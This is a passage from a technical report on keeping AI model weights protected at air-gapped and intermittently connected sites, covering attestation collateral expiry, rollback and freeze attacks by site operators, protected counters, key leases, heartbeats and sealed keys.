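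According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel disclosed recovery number 20 on August 12, 2025, and made it the default a year later. It disclosed number 21, which concerns only TDX, on February 10, 2026, and will make it the default on February 10, 2027. A site that downloads default collateral in early December 2026 therefore gets files that are valid for 30 days but leave out TDX fixes from ten months earlier.

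The delay gives infrastructure owners time to patch, but it also lets an operator run vulnerable machines without withholding anything. Fortanix reported this to Intel in September 2024, pointing out that an infrastructure provider could put off security updates for 12 months without the workload owner being able to tell.

Intel responded by making the recovery numbers easier to use. Its collateral contains a field called tcbEvaluationDataNumber, which goes up with each recovery. Intel now publishes a signed list of recent numbers and lets customers request collateral for a particular one. A developer can set a minimum number in the release policy, and the verifier will then reject default collateral with a lower number. Developers who ship to isolated sites should do this, because otherwise the operator's download setting determines which flaws the verifier takes into account.

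If the developer's policy sets a minimum of 21 and Intel has since announced 22, an air-gapped verifier will keep accepting 21 until someone brings in a new policy.

### Certificate status without a nonce

An isolated site has to leave the nonce out of its certificate-status requests because a saved response cannot match a new nonce. Without the nonce, the site operator can replay an old "good" response.

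If the verifier enforces the next-update time and answers last 24 hours, a replayed answer works for at most a day, which seems tolerable. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documents a cache that keeps each answer until the next-update time or for a period the customer chooses, whichever is shorter.

That cache can cover an outage of a few hours at an intermittently connected site, but not the wait between couriers at an air-gapped one. To restart a server after the first day, the air-gapped site has to accept expired answers as well, so the developer has to set the age limit rather than rely on NVIDIA's expiry date.

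### TCB recovery by courier

A TCB recovery is harder than a routine renewal because data has to travel in both directions and in the right order. Intel's documented offline procedure is the same round trip as the first registration.

When a fix needs new microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, Intel can't generate all the new certificates for a server with several processors until that server is patched. Its service returns "Not available" in place of each missing certificate. The client program warns the administrator and offers to save the affected servers' details in a file so that someone can repeat the request after patching. Meanwhile, the site's cache supplies the certificate it holds with the highest patch level.

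On a connected site, the administrator patches the server and tries again. On an air-gapped site, the recovery takes three journeys:

1. A courier brings in the firmware update. An administrator installs it and restarts the server.
2. The server's new registration details go out.
3. The new certificate comes in.

Between the first journey and the third, a fully patched server can fail attestation. Its old certificate describes the old patch level, so a verifier that already has the new TCB Info will report the server as out of date. Installing the patch may also have required a restart, which would have erased the model's key from memory. The site could then be unable to unlock the weights, even though its server is safer than before.

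An administrator can avoid this by importing the new TCB Info only after the new certificate has arrived, as long as the old TCB Info hasn't expired. Alternatively, the developer's policy can accept an out-of-date status for a limited period.

Recovery 21 covers only flaws in the TDX module, which an administrator can replace while the server is running if the host software supports it, or with a restart if not. Intel doesn't require a new registration when only the TDX module is affected, so the site can finish the recovery with one delivery. Other fixes need a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer, and some of those also need a cold reset. Someone should check which kind of fix each server needs before a courier leaves, because a missing BIOS file delays the recovery by a whole delivery cycle.

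According to AMD's specification, customers can shorten the process by requesting certificates for patch levels higher than those of any released firmware, so a courier could deliver the certificate before the update exists. However, its list of errors says that the service refuses any value above the latest. Both statements could be true if AMD raises the limit shortly before each release, but a site should try the request before relying on it.

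Intel stops assessing an old processor for vulnerabilities when it reaches its End of Servicing Lifetime. The processor can't get a positive result with the collateral for the first recovery after that date, whatever its owner installs. An operator with ageing servers therefore has a strong reason to keep using the old collateral, even with no interest in stealing the weights.

### Grace periods

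After a security update, Intel's first attestation service, for the older SGX technology, waited a fixed grace period before reporting unpatched machines as out of date. Some customers wanted a longer period, some a shorter one, and some none. In the current system, customers run their own verifiers, and Intel defines no grace period for expired collateral but lets each customer create one.

The simplest way to gain time to patch is to delay importing new collateral. Intel suggests downloading the old version the day before the new one appears and using it until it expires, which gives about 30 days. An operator carrying out a freeze attack does the same thing, so a developer couldn't tell a careful administrator from a dishonest one from the files alone.

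The other method uses Intel's verification library, which reports whether the collateral has expired and lets the calling program ignore the warning indefinitely. The library also reports the date of the platform's patch level, so a policy can allow a set number of days for patching. Intel's hosted verifier reports similar information, including the security advisories that apply.

Accepting an unpatched machine is a smaller risk than accepting expired collateral, although Intel discusses them together. If the collateral is current, the developer knows which flaws the machine has and can judge whether anyone at the site could exploit them. A machine accepted on expired collateral may have a flaw or a revoked certificate that the developer did not account for in the policy.

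### Forty-five days at one site

In this example, an air-gapped site has Intel servers and a courier every 45 days. Someone downloads and imports the collateral on day 0. Intel announces a flaw in the servers' firmware on day 2. The collateral expires on day 30, and the next courier arrives on day 45 with a patch and the early version of the new collateral. The developer's policy requires an up-to-date patch level. The table gives the result, based only on the processor checks, if a server restarts and requests the key.

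| Day | Situation | Verifier that enforces expiry | Verifier that ignores expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | New collateral, no known flaw | Accepts | Accepts |
| 2 | Intel announces the flaw; the site has no word of it | Accepts a vulnerable server | Accepts a vulnerable server |
| 3–29 | No change | Accepts a vulnerable server | Accepts a vulnerable server |
| 30 | Collateral expires | Refuses every Intel server | Accepts, with an expiry warning |
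| 31–44 | No change | Refuses every Intel server | Accepts, with an expiry warning |
| 45 | The administrator imports the new collateral | Refuses until the server passes as patched | Refuses until the server passes as patched |

The verifier that enforces expiry accepts vulnerable servers for 28 days and then refuses all servers for 15. A model that is already running keeps running unless its key has a time limit, but a power cut on day 33 would leave the site without the model for 12 days. The refusal period would also recur, because collateral from day 45 expires on day 75 and the next courier comes on day 90. Servers therefore can't restart on one day in three.

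How soon the server can pass attestation after day 45 depends on the flaw. If the flaw is in the TDX module, an administrator can install the new module and the server can pass the same day. If the fix needs microcode and a new certificate, the registration details can leave with the courier on day 45 at the earliest, and the certificate comes back on day 90. Without a grace period in the policy, the server can't unlock the weights for those 45 days.

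A default download would change the last row. The collateral that arrives on day 45 and every later delivery would still list the unpatched server as up to date, until the 12 months end around day 367. Both verifiers would accept the server until then, provided that each delivery arrived before the previous one expired or the verifier ignored expiry.

The GPU checks would fail much sooner. If NVIDIA's certificate-status responses last 24 hours, as in the 2024 sample, a response downloaded on day 0 expires on day 1. A verifier that enforces every date would then block model restarts for 44 of the 45 days. No air-gapped site could operate that way, so the developer has to relax NVIDIA's expiry date whether or not it relaxes Intel's.

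### Refusing or continuing

The Update Framework's *Security* page supports refusing: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." If a verifier ignores expiry, a freeze attack can continue indefinitely. In the example above, a dishonest operator could throw away the disk on day 45 and keep restarting vulnerable servers for years.

Refusing requests when updates are late is a better defence at an air-gapped site than on the open internet. Online, an attacker who can block downloads can use a strict verifier to shut down someone else's service. At an air-gapped site, the operator is best placed to withhold updates, but an operator who did so would soon lose access to the model.

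An honest operator whose courier is delayed by a storm also loses access. The site may have bought the model for the kind of emergency that stops couriers. If administrators expect the verifier to lock them out at such times, they will look for ways to switch the check off, and they may leave it off.

Without a current revocation list, Anjuna's Policy Manager, which checks attestation and releases secrets, rejects every AMD server. It also rejects any list an administrator imports that AMD's root key didn't sign, that has a lower number than the stored list, or that has passed its next-update time. The number check prevents rollback to an older list, and the date check limits how long an attacker can keep a site on an outdated one.

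By default, the Policy Manager also stops trusting a revocation list 24 hours after storing it, even if the list's next-update time is much later. For offline sites, Anjuna suggests either loading lists more often than the limit requires or setting the limit to 0, which leaves only AMD's next-update time. Setting it to 0 probably gives up little security, because an operator could presumably restart the 24 hours every morning by loading the same list again. The count starts when the software stores the list, not when AMD issues it, and the documented checks reject a lower list number but don't mention an equal one. The next-update time is harder to bypass because AMD signed it.

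Anjuna also provides an emergency override that suspends the revocation check for up to 168 hours. The software still verifies the rest of the certificate chain and logs a warning at every attestation. Anjuna's troubleshooting advice mentions the override as a way to restore service when nobody can supply a current revocation list. But an administrator can issue the command repeatedly before each period ends, so the time limit only protects against forgetting to turn the check back on. If the operator's own staff can issue the command, the developer should assume that revocation checking is optional at that site.

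At most isolated sites, the verifier should probably refuse collateral once it passes an age limit that the developer sets to match the courier's schedule. Suppose the courier comes every C days, and D is the longest delivery delay plus the time between download and planned delivery, in days. The limit should then be C + D days. If C is 45 and D is 15, the limit is 60 days. A site that keeps to this schedule never gets locked out, but a freeze attack can last up to 60 days instead of 30.

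Intel's past TCB recoveries give a rough idea of how much risk the extra 30 days add. Intel carried out five between February 2024 and February 2026, or about one every six months. At that rate, a 30-day period has about a one-in-six chance of including a new recovery, and a 60-day period about one in three. The chance for a particular server is lower because not every recovery affects every processor. These odds assume an honest site. A dishonest operator can wait for an announcement and then stop importing updates, and will get nearly the full 60 days if the last download was recent.

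The developer should count a file's age from the time the chip maker issued it, so that reloading the file doesn't reset its age. The age limit should be set in the measured virtual machine image or in a policy that the developer signs, since an administrator could raise a limit in an ordinary settings file. NVIDIA's certificate status needs a limit of the same length, because a shorter one would lock the weights before the other limit was reached. If the developer thinks 60 days is too long, the site will have to send its courier more often.

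## Clocks, counters and restored snapshots

A 60-day age limit on collateral is useless if the site operator can set the clock back by 60 days. The developer needs a time source the operator can't change, or rules that still work when the date is wrong.

Some rules, such as a lease that permits use of a key for a limited time, need only elapsed time. Others, such as the expiry of a revocation list, need today's date. Current processors can measure elapsed time well while a virtual machine is running, but they lose the count when it stops, and they don't supply a date that the operator can't alter.

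### Elapsed time while the model runs

Intel and AMD processors have a time-stamp counter (TSC) that goes up at a fixed rate. In *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, Dadhania (2023) explained how the hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines, can interfere with it. In an ordinary virtual machine, each reading combines the raw count with a ratio and an offset, and the hypervisor can change both. An operator could make a 30-day lease last a year by slowing the count.

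AMD's Secure TSC feature stops the hypervisor from changing these settings after launch. The hypervisor could still try to intercept the instruction that reads the counter and return a false value. A Linux change by Dadhania (2025), in *x86/sev*, shuts down the virtual machine if this happens. Secure TSC is optional, so the developer's image should not request the key when the feature is off.

The count is accurate enough for leases. The frequency that AMD's hardware reports to the virtual machine is typically about 0.2% off, according to *x86/sev* (2025), a Linux patch that corrects it. Without the patch, the error adds up to about three hours over 60 days.

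Intel TDX has a protected counter as standard. Intel (2025) specifies that it starts at 0 when the host initialises the virtual machine, only goes up, and can't be changed from inside the virtual machine. The host chooses the counter's frequency at initialisation, but the TDX module scales the counter and reports the frequency to the virtual machine. Nakajima (2023), writing in *x86/tdx*, a discussion among Linux developers, says the virtual machine can't run if the host later tampers with the underlying counter. The operator can therefore stop the virtual machine but can't slow its clock.

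The protection does not help if software uses a different clock. In the same discussion, Shutemov (2023, *x86/tdx*) pointed out that Linux ranked kvmclock, a clock supplied by the host, above the TSC. The developer should disable kvmclock in the image. Intel gives similar advice in its security guide for Linux guests, which lists host-controlled time as a threat to rollback prevention.

A site that runs its verifier or key broker in an SGX enclave, which protects one program rather than a whole virtual machine, doesn't get this protection. *TriHaRd* (2025) explains that the operating system can rewrite the counter that such a program reads. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) describes the counters in TDX and SEV-SNP as protected even against a malicious hypervisor, but notes that researchers are still looking for attacks on these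 systems.

TDX can also give a virtual machine the date, as the number of seconds since January 1, 1970. However, the TDX module calculates it from a value the host supplies, and Intel warns that the virtual machine must treat the date as untrusted.

### Time while the machine is off

When a server restarts, the developer's software runs in a new virtual machine whose counter starts over. The software can save its running total to disk, but the total won't include the time the server was off.

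A trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip found in most servers, has a clock that survives a restart, but this clock also measures only powered-on time. tpm2-tools' *tpm2_readclock* lists four values that the chip reports:

- The time since the chip last powered on, in milliseconds
- The total powered-on time since someone last cleared the chip
- The number of resets since then
- The number of restarts after an orderly suspension

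The reference code in the Trusted Computing Group's TPM standard, *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014), lets the chip's owner move its clock forward but not back. The chip saves the clock's value only at intervals, so the clock can lose a little of its count in a power cut. TPM code in Android's repository marks the clock as unsafe after such a shutdown.

A TPM can therefore show that a server has restarted, but not whether it was off for six minutes or six months.

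A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and signs data, could supply the date if it has a battery-backed clock. The verifier would send it a nonce, and the HSM would sign the nonce together with the date. RFC 3161 defines a standard format for signed timestamps. But if the site's own administrators can set the HSM's clock, the signature doesn't prove that the date is correct. The developer would have to set the clock before delivery and keep the credentials for changing it. When the battery ran out, the HSM would have to be replaced or the developer would have to visit the site.

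| Source | Elapsed time | Date | While the server is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Secure TSC | Yes | No | Stops; a new virtual machine starts a new count |
| Intel TDX counter | Yes | No | Stops; a new virtual machine starts at 0 |
| TPM clock | Powered-on time only | No | Stops, then continues from the saved value |
| HSM with a battery-backed clock | Yes | Yes, if the operator can't set it | Continues until the battery runs out |

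### A signed message instead of a clock

RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) describes three ways to show that evidence is recent. The first is a nonce, and the second is a signed timestamp, which needs trustworthy, synchronised clocks. The third is an epoch identifier, a value that a distributor sends out at intervals. Machines include the latest identifier in their evidence and the verifier checks that it is current, so only the distributor needs a clock.

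*Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) turns the third idea into a draft standard. An epoch marker can contain a date, an arbitrary value or a number that always increases, and the distributor signs it.

The scheme could work with couriers, though it wasn't designed for them. Each time a courier leaves, the developer signs a message containing the date and the next number in a series. The on-site verifier checks the signature, rejects the message if its number isn't higher than the last, and otherwise stores it. The verifier can then combine the date with the processor's protected counter.

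Suppose the developer dates a message March 1. It arrives on March 11, and the server then runs for 20 days. The verifier can calculate that the date is March 21 or later, although the real date is March 31. In general, if E is the date in the message and R is the running time since the verifier accepted it, the date is at least E + R. When another message arrives, the verifier keeps the later of the new message's date and the minimum it has already calculated. An operator therefore can't use saved messages to move the verifier's date backwards.

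A minimum date can prove that a file has expired but can't prove that it is still valid. For that, the verifier needs a latest possible date, which it can get by sending out a nonce:

1. On March 1, the verifier creates a nonce, and a courier takes it to the developer.
2. On March 15, the developer signs a message with the nonce and the date.
3. On April 15, the message reaches the site, and the verifier's counter shows that 45 days have passed since it created the nonce.

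The developer must have signed the message during those 45 days, so today's date is between March 15 and April 29, 45 days later. RFC 9334 describes a similar combination of a nonce and timestamps for machines with a trustworthy clock that isn't synchronised.

The range of possible dates is wide because the courier is slow. A verifier that uses the latest possible date will refuse some files that are still valid, while using the earliest will let it accept some that have expired. For most air-gapped sites, the earliest date seems more practical, provided the age limit is short enough to allow for the error. The nonce method also requires the machine holding the nonce to stay on for the full 45 days, because a restart would lose part of the count of elapsed time.

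The operator can also withhold a courier's epoch message, just as it can withhold a revocation list. Birkholz and colleagues note that detecting lost or reordered messages doesn't prevent delay.

With a 45-day epoch, the operator could also replay evidence up to 45 days old, so the verifier should still use its own nonce for each check. Anyone who steals the developer's signing key can sign a message with any date.

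For slow links, the *Epoch Markers* draft by Birkholz and colleagues suggests supplying a list of markers in advance, which the machine uses one at a time. The list shows the order of events but not the time between them, so a dishonest operator could wait a year before using the next marker and leave no sign of the delay.

### How an old disk revives a lease

All these methods depend on the software keeping a record of something like the last epoch number or the hours left on a lease. At most sites that record is on a disk, which the operator can copy.

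Suppose a lease allows 30 days of running time. On day 3, the operator copies the disk, which records 27 days left. When the lease runs out on day 30, the operator shuts down the virtual machine, restores the copy and starts again with 27 days. This is a rollback attack, and the operator can repeat it indefinitely.

Encryption doesn't stop an attacker from restoring an old record. Sealing a record encrypts it so that only the same chip running the same software can open it, but the old record was sealed in the same way and still opens. A hash of the disk doesn't help either if it is stored on the same disk. *Rollbaccine* (2025), a design for protecting storage, points out that an attacker can restore the hash along with the data.

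The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only go up. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how the software increases the counter and seals its record with the new value as a version number. At start-up, the record's version number must match the counter. If the counter is at 30 and the restored record has version 3, the software refuses to continue.

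If the power fails after the counter increases but before the new record is written, the record will be one version behind the counter, which looks like an attack. To avoid locking out an honest site, the software can write the new record first and then increase the counter. At start-up, it accepts a record one version ahead of the counter and immediately increases the counter to match. This is safe only if the software waits until the counter has increased before using the new record.

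The software should deduct each hour of lease time before that hour begins. If it deducts the hour afterward, the operator can cut the power after 59 minutes and lose no lease time. Deducting in advance does mean that an honest site loses up to an hour of its lease at each unexpected restart.

The counter can be in a TPM or an HSM. *CRISP* (2024) uses a small USB computer whose flash memory has an area protected against replay. All these devices are outside the confidential VM, so the host relays every message. The software must have an authenticated connection to one particular device, or the operator could substitute a fake that always returns the old counter value.

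### Speed and wear

Hardware counters' reputation for being slow comes largely from experiments with older Intel SGX enclaves. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured about 60 milliseconds per increment, and about 12 operations a second with a simulated counter of that speed. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reached 13 increments a second and cited other measurements of 4 to 17.

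Those speeds are a problem for a database that must protect every transaction, but a lease record that changes once an hour needs only one increment an hour. Wear could matter more, because *CRISP* describes TPM counters as rather short-lived and hourly updates add up to 43,800 increments in five years. A developer should check that figure against the device's rated life.

The number of hardware counters can also be limited. *SvTPM* (2019), a design for protecting virtual TPMs, had only 256 available. One counter can be enough if, as in *Trust Management as a Service*, a central program keeps the latest fingerprint of every protected file and uses the counter to protect its own record.

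### Sharing the counter among several machines

Another approach keeps the count on several protected machines. Suppose three machines each store the latest value, and every update needs confirmation from at least two. Any two machines will include at least one that confirmed the last update. If the operator restores one machine to an older state, the other two can still supply the right number, but two restored machines can both report the same old number.

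ROTE uses a group of this kind to run a counter service. According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), Nimble instead keeps chains of hashes, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and a majority of its machines sign each new entry. Unlike ROTE, Nimble also has a procedure for replacing members of the group.

These groups are fast. *CRISP* reports times of 1 to about 15 milliseconds for four ROTE servers, with no limit on the number of counter increases. *Rollbaccine* classes Nimble as resistant to rollback but not automatic, and offers its own design as a way to protect applications without changing them. That design copies the disk's contents to backup machines. Without them, it can detect a rollback but can't recover from one.

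Replicated counters are weaker at an isolated site because one operator controls all the machines. ROTE keeps its counters in memory, and *Trust Management as a Service* reports that people consider it less robust than a hardware counter for that reason. An operator can turn off the whole group at once and restart every member from an old disk. The group must then either stop or accept the old count. Replication protects well against a failed machine or one dishonest administrator with access to a minority of the machines. To protect against the site operator, the developer still needs either a hardware counter or a group member somewhere the operator can't reach, and an air-gapped site can't have the second.

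### Four tests

The table shows how each mechanism performs when something goes wrong, assuming the operator can restore any disk but can't break into the protected hardware.

| Mechanism | Clock set back | Machine cloned | Off for six months | Counter device replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected TSC | Unaffected while the virtual machine runs | Doesn't detect it | Doesn't count it | Unaffected |
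| TPM clock | Unaffected, but supplies no date | Doesn't detect it | Shows a restart but not its length | Lost if the TPM was the device |
| HSM with a battery-backed clock | Supplies the right date | Doesn't detect it | Counts it | Lost if the HSM was the device |
| Hardware counter | Exposes an old disk, not a wrong date | Detects it if both copies must keep updating | Doesn't count it | Blocks the site until someone resets it |
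| ROTE or Nimble | Exposes an old disk if a majority is intact | Detects it if both copies must keep updating | Doesn't count it | Survives the loss of a minority |
| Courier's epoch message | Sets a minimum date | Doesn't detect it | Corrects the date once a current message arrives | Can carry the developer's permission to reset |

An operator can make a revocation list that expired on May 1 appear valid by setting the host's clock from June 1 back to April 1 and restarting the server. If the software saved the date before the restart, it can refuse to accept an earlier one. The operator can then restore a disk from April, which replaces the saved date with an older one, but the hardware counter exposes the restore. The software needs the saved date as well as the counter because the counter contains no date.

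Cloning is harder to detect. If the operator copies the disk to a different server, the sealed record won't open. But a second virtual machine on the same server has the same chip and software, so it can open the record. Checking the counter only at start-up wouldn't catch this. The first virtual machine could start at version 13, and the operator could then copy its disk and start a second, which would move the counter to 14. The first would keep running because it wouldn't check again. If both must update the counter every hour, the first stops at its next update because the counter is at 14 instead of 13.

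If the server is off for six months, only a clock with its own battery measures that time. A lease that counts running hours remains accurate because the weights were unusable while the server was off. However, the verifier may treat collateral from before the shutdown as six months newer than it is. A new epoch message corrects this, but a dishonest operator won't supply one. Without an HSM clock, the developer could require a new epoch message after every restart. That would prevent the error if each message had to include a nonce created after the restart, but the site would then have to wait for a courier's round trip after even a brief power cut.

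When a counter device is replaced, the new counter doesn't match the sealed record, so the software can't distinguish a broken device from a rollback attack. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* proposes transferring the counter's value with the rest of a program's state and stopping the program if the value doesn't load correctly. This works for a planned move, when the old machine can still supply the value, but not after the device has failed.

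After a device fails, the developer can sign a message that names the new device and sets its starting value. But an operator could pretend that the old device had failed, then use both. Before approving a replacement, the developer should ask for the old device back or wait until its lease is certain to have expired. With Nimble, a site could replace one failed member without losing the count, but the developer would need to approve changes to the group. Otherwise, the operator could replace members until most of them held an old count.

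## How long a released key stays usable

With a protected clock and counter, software at an isolated site can tell when a time limit has run out. The developer also has to decide what the limit applies to, because receiving a key starts several things that last for different lengths of time, and stopping one may not stop the others.

### Four lifetimes

The encrypted key file, Enc(K, D), never stops working by itself. It is smaller than a kilobyte, anyone at the site can copy it, and every copy works for as long as someone has the wrapping key K. An expiry date in the file does not by itself prevent decryption after that date.

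Permission to use the key is a rule that a program enforces. A key broker might release D only until June 30, or a signed lease might let a virtual machine run the model for 30 days.

The plaintext key and weights last until software overwrites them or the memory loses power. The software can erase D as soon as it has decrypted the files, but the weights have to stay in GPU memory while the model runs. According to Linux kernel documentation, suspending an Intel server resets TDX and permanently destroys its confidential VMs, so putting the server to sleep doesn't preserve the key or the weights.

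The running service, the program that answers requests, can stop while the weights are still in memory, for example if it crashes but the rest of the virtual machine keeps running.

| | Begins when | Ends when | Effect of an expired lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted key file | The developer creates it | Someone deletes every copy, or destroys K | None |
| Permission | The developer grants it | Its time limit runs out | Ends |
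| Plaintext key and weights | The virtual machine decrypts them | Software erases them, or the power goes off | None, unless the software acts |
| Running service | The model starts taking requests | The program stops | None, unless the software acts |

### Making an expired lease stop the model

A model keeps running after its lease expires, because neither the GPU nor the processor checks the lease before reading the weights from memory. Destroying the developer's copy of K doesn't stop the model either, since the server needs K only at startup.

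Only software inside the confidential VM can end the service on time. That software has to be in the measured image, or an administrator could remove it. At expiry it should refuse new requests, erase D if it still has a copy, and shut down the VM. Stopping only the model program is riskier, because pieces of the weights may remain in the driver's buffers or the operating system's file cache. The VM should also shut down if the timer program crashes. Otherwise, anyone who found a way to crash the timer could keep using the model indefinitely.

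The site operator's one way around the timer is to pause the virtual machine before the lease expires, which is possible because the host's software decides when the machine gets processor time. A paused machine can't answer requests, but its timer also stops, so the weights stay in memory after the lease expires. When the operator resumes the machine, its software can read the protected counter to see how much time has passed and shut down before answering any requests.

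Pausing therefore gives the operator no extra use of the model, but it keeps the decrypted weights on site, behind the hardware's memory encryption, for as long as the power stays on. An operator who expected researchers to publish a new attack on that encryption could wait for it.

### Release at every start

In the connected start described earlier, the broker releases the key with no time limit, so the server contacts the broker again only after a restart.

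If a ship loses contact for 20 days and has a brief power cut on day 3, its crew goes without the model for the remaining 17 days. A dishonest operator with a reliable power supply, however, can run the model for years after the developer has withdrawn permission.

The developer can limit how long a released key stays usable by building a maximum running time into the image. If the virtual machine shuts down after 30 days and has to request the key again, the developer has in effect granted a 30-day lease, with an interruption at every renewal.

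### Google's 30-minute heartbeat

A heartbeat is a message that a machine and the developer's service exchange at short intervals. If the messages stop, the machine stops work. Google uses a heartbeat for Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected, a product that runs Gemini models on a customer's premises.

According to Google Cloud, the product needs a constant internet connection. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential VMs shut down and stay down until the heartbeat resumes. Customers whose machines fail attestation have to contact their Google representative.

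The customer buys a Dell server in an exact configuration, with two Intel processors and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and a Google technician visits to install the software. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists the outside connections that the customer's firewall must allow, including those for Google's attestation service, model downloads, Google's time servers and Intel TDX attestation. The customer also subscribes to Intel's certificate service and gives Google the API keys, presumably so that Google can fetch the server's certificates. The order includes the server's service tag and the identifiers of its disk drives, which would help Google recognise the server.

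Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* states that the purpose is to protect model weights and prompts while they are in use. Dell describes the models as encrypted from system memory to GPU memory.

Google's description doesn't give the interval between heartbeats or identify the program that performs the shutdown, and both affect how strong the protection is. If measured software inside the confidential VM performs the shutdown, the operator can't prevent it. If management software on the host does, the developer has to trust that the operator can't tamper with the host. Google supplies and manages the host software too, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, but the customer owns the server and has it on site.

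The heartbeat gives Google tight control. If Google withdraws permission, the model should stop within about half an hour, and each exchange is also a chance to check the machine against current collateral. But the heartbeat makes the model less reliable for the customer. A cut cable or a mistaken firewall rule that lasts 31 minutes stops the model even if its server is working perfectly. A fault of the same length in Google's attestation service could also stop it, perhaps at many customers' sites at once.

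Problems with access credentials can interrupt the service separately. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) list a known problem with service account keys, which programs use to identify themselves. After 14 days, a key can no longer create the credentials that give access to the model. A program with an old key could therefore be unable to get new credentials even while the model is running normally with a good heartbeat. Google released the product as a public preview on September 3, 2025.

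### Leases of days or weeks

A lease works like a heartbeat with a longer countdown. The developer signs a message that identifies the virtual machine and allows it to run the model for a time L. The software measures this time with the processor's protected counter and requests a new lease at intervals of r.

If the software renews an L-day key lease every r days, the site can keep using the key through any outage of up to L − r days. With a 30-day lease renewed every 7 days, the site has 30 days left if the link fails just after a renewal and 23 if it fails just before the next one. If outages begin at random moments, the average time left is L − r/2, or 26.5 days in this example.

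A permission can last up to L after the developer withdraws it. At an honest site with a working link, the model runs for at most r after the decision, because the software shuts down when its next renewal request receives a signed refusal. But an operator who wants to keep the model can cut the link before the refusal arrives and use up the last lease, so the developer has to plan for L.

| Lease (L) | Renewed every (r) | Outage the site always survives (L − r) | Longest use after withdrawal (L) |
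|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 29 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 30 days | 7 days | 23 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 29 days | 30 days |
| 24 days | 1 day | 23 days | 24 days |
| 60 days | 45 days | 15 days | 60 days |

A 30-minute lease renewed each minute is close to what Google's customers get. Moving to a 30-day lease renewed weekly lets the site survive an outage roughly 1,100 times as long, but it also lets a dishonest operator keep the model 1,440 times as long after withdrawal. Every choice of L involves this tradeoff, because the software can't distinguish an outage from an operator unplugging the cable.

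Choosing r is easier. A renewal is a tiny message, so an intermittently connected site should renew whenever it has a link. With daily rather than weekly renewal, the developer could shorten the lease from 30 days to 24 and still leave the site its 23 days of safety. A ship that is never out of contact for more than 21 days could manage with a 22-day lease.

Air-gapped sites can't choose r, because r is the interval between couriers. With a courier every 45 days, a 30-day lease would leave the site without the model for the last 15 days of every cycle. A 60-day lease allows for a courier who is 15 days late. The same reasoning led to the 60-day age limit on collateral.

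Transit time reduces the margin further if the lease runs from the day the developer signs it. If the lease takes T days to arrive, the site can tolerate a delay of only L − r − T. Starting the countdown when the site loads the lease would avoid this, but a dishonest operator could then store leases and load them one after another. The developer could prevent that by giving each lease an expiry date as well as a length, though enforcing the date depends on the site's clock being correct.

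Leases limit the use of a model much better than they limit theft. An operator who finds a way to read the confidential VM's memory can copy a 100-gigabyte model to a disk that writes 2 gigabytes per second in 50 seconds, which is well within even the 30-minute heartbeat. A short lease still helps when the developer learns of a flaw before the operator exploits it, because the weights leave memory sooner.

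A lease also doesn't restore the key after a power cut. A site with 25 days left on its lease still needs D to restart the server, and if it can't reach a broker, it needs a copy saved on its own disk.

### Sealed keys

Software can seal D as it seals a lease record, by encrypting it with a sealing key S, and then recover it after a restart without contacting anyone. The chip derives S from a secret of its own and, if the software requests it, from the software's measurement.

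AMD supports this in SEV-SNP. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a request that gives a virtual machine a key derived from a root key, and lists sealing as one use of that key. A Linux patch by Singh, an AMD engineer, defines the request's fields. The software making the request selects the root key and which of the virtual machine's properties to mix in, and can supply separate version numbers for itself and the firmware.

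Those choices are easy to get wrong. When Singh proposed the feature, a reviewer asked whether a request with no guest-specific inputs would give two virtual machines on one server the same key, and Singh replied that it could work. A shared key might be convenient for two cooperating programs, but with model weights it would let the operator start its own virtual machine on the server, request the same key and unseal D. The developer's software must therefore include its own measurement in the request.

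Intel's older SGX technology has sealing keys, but TDX lacked them when *Loose SEAL* appeared on a forum run by Flashbots, a blockchain research company. The post suggests that Intel may have left them out because sealed data is open to replay, the attack that hardware counters guard against. It notes that a virtual machine can already use a persistent key in a TPM instead, or recover what it lost from other machines that are still running.

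The post proposes a third arrangement: an SGX enclave on the same server supplies sealing keys to the TDX virtual machine. The enclave would have to check the virtual machine's evidence before releasing a key, so it would act as a small on-site key broker.

Recovery from other machines suits a site with several servers. A server that restarts sends its evidence to another server, which checks it and sends back D. This works well when one server fails but not when a power cut stops them all, so at least one server needs a separate power supply.

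A physical TPM keeps its secrets through a power cut, but it cannot easily identify the confidential VM. Its measurements normally cover the host's firmware and operating system, while the processor measures the VM. A TPM that checks only the host's measurements would release the key to any VM on that host, including one the operator wrote. The VM could authenticate with a password, but it would have nowhere safe to store the password across a restart.

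A virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip, does not solve the problem, because its own secrets also need protection. If it runs on the host, the operator can read them. If it runs inside the protected memory, they disappear at shutdown unless something else seals them. On AMD processors, the derived key can seal them. On a TDX server without sealing keys, a virtual TPM needs the same outside help as the virtual machine.

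#### What a firmware update does to the seal

Firmware updates can break a seal. If the software ties S to the current firmware version, the chip derives a different S after the update, and the old file no longer opens. The software can't reseal D in advance, because the chip can't derive the new S until the new firmware is running, and the restart that installs the firmware erases D from memory.

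A sealed file can stay readable after a firmware update if the new firmware can derive the keys of earlier versions. On SGX, an enclave on a patched processor can request the key for an older patch level, open the old file and seal it again at the new level, while an enclave on an unpatched processor can't obtain the newer key. AMD's key request has a field for a firmware version, which suggests that software can do something similar on SEV-SNP. A developer should test the whole sequence on a spare server with the same processor before any site installs an update.

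Leaving the firmware version out of S would keep the file readable through every update, but it would also let the operator reinstall old firmware with a known flaw and unseal D on it. With a TPM, updating measured host firmware changes the measurements, so the TPM won't unseal a key sealed to the old values unless the developer has approved the new ones in advance.

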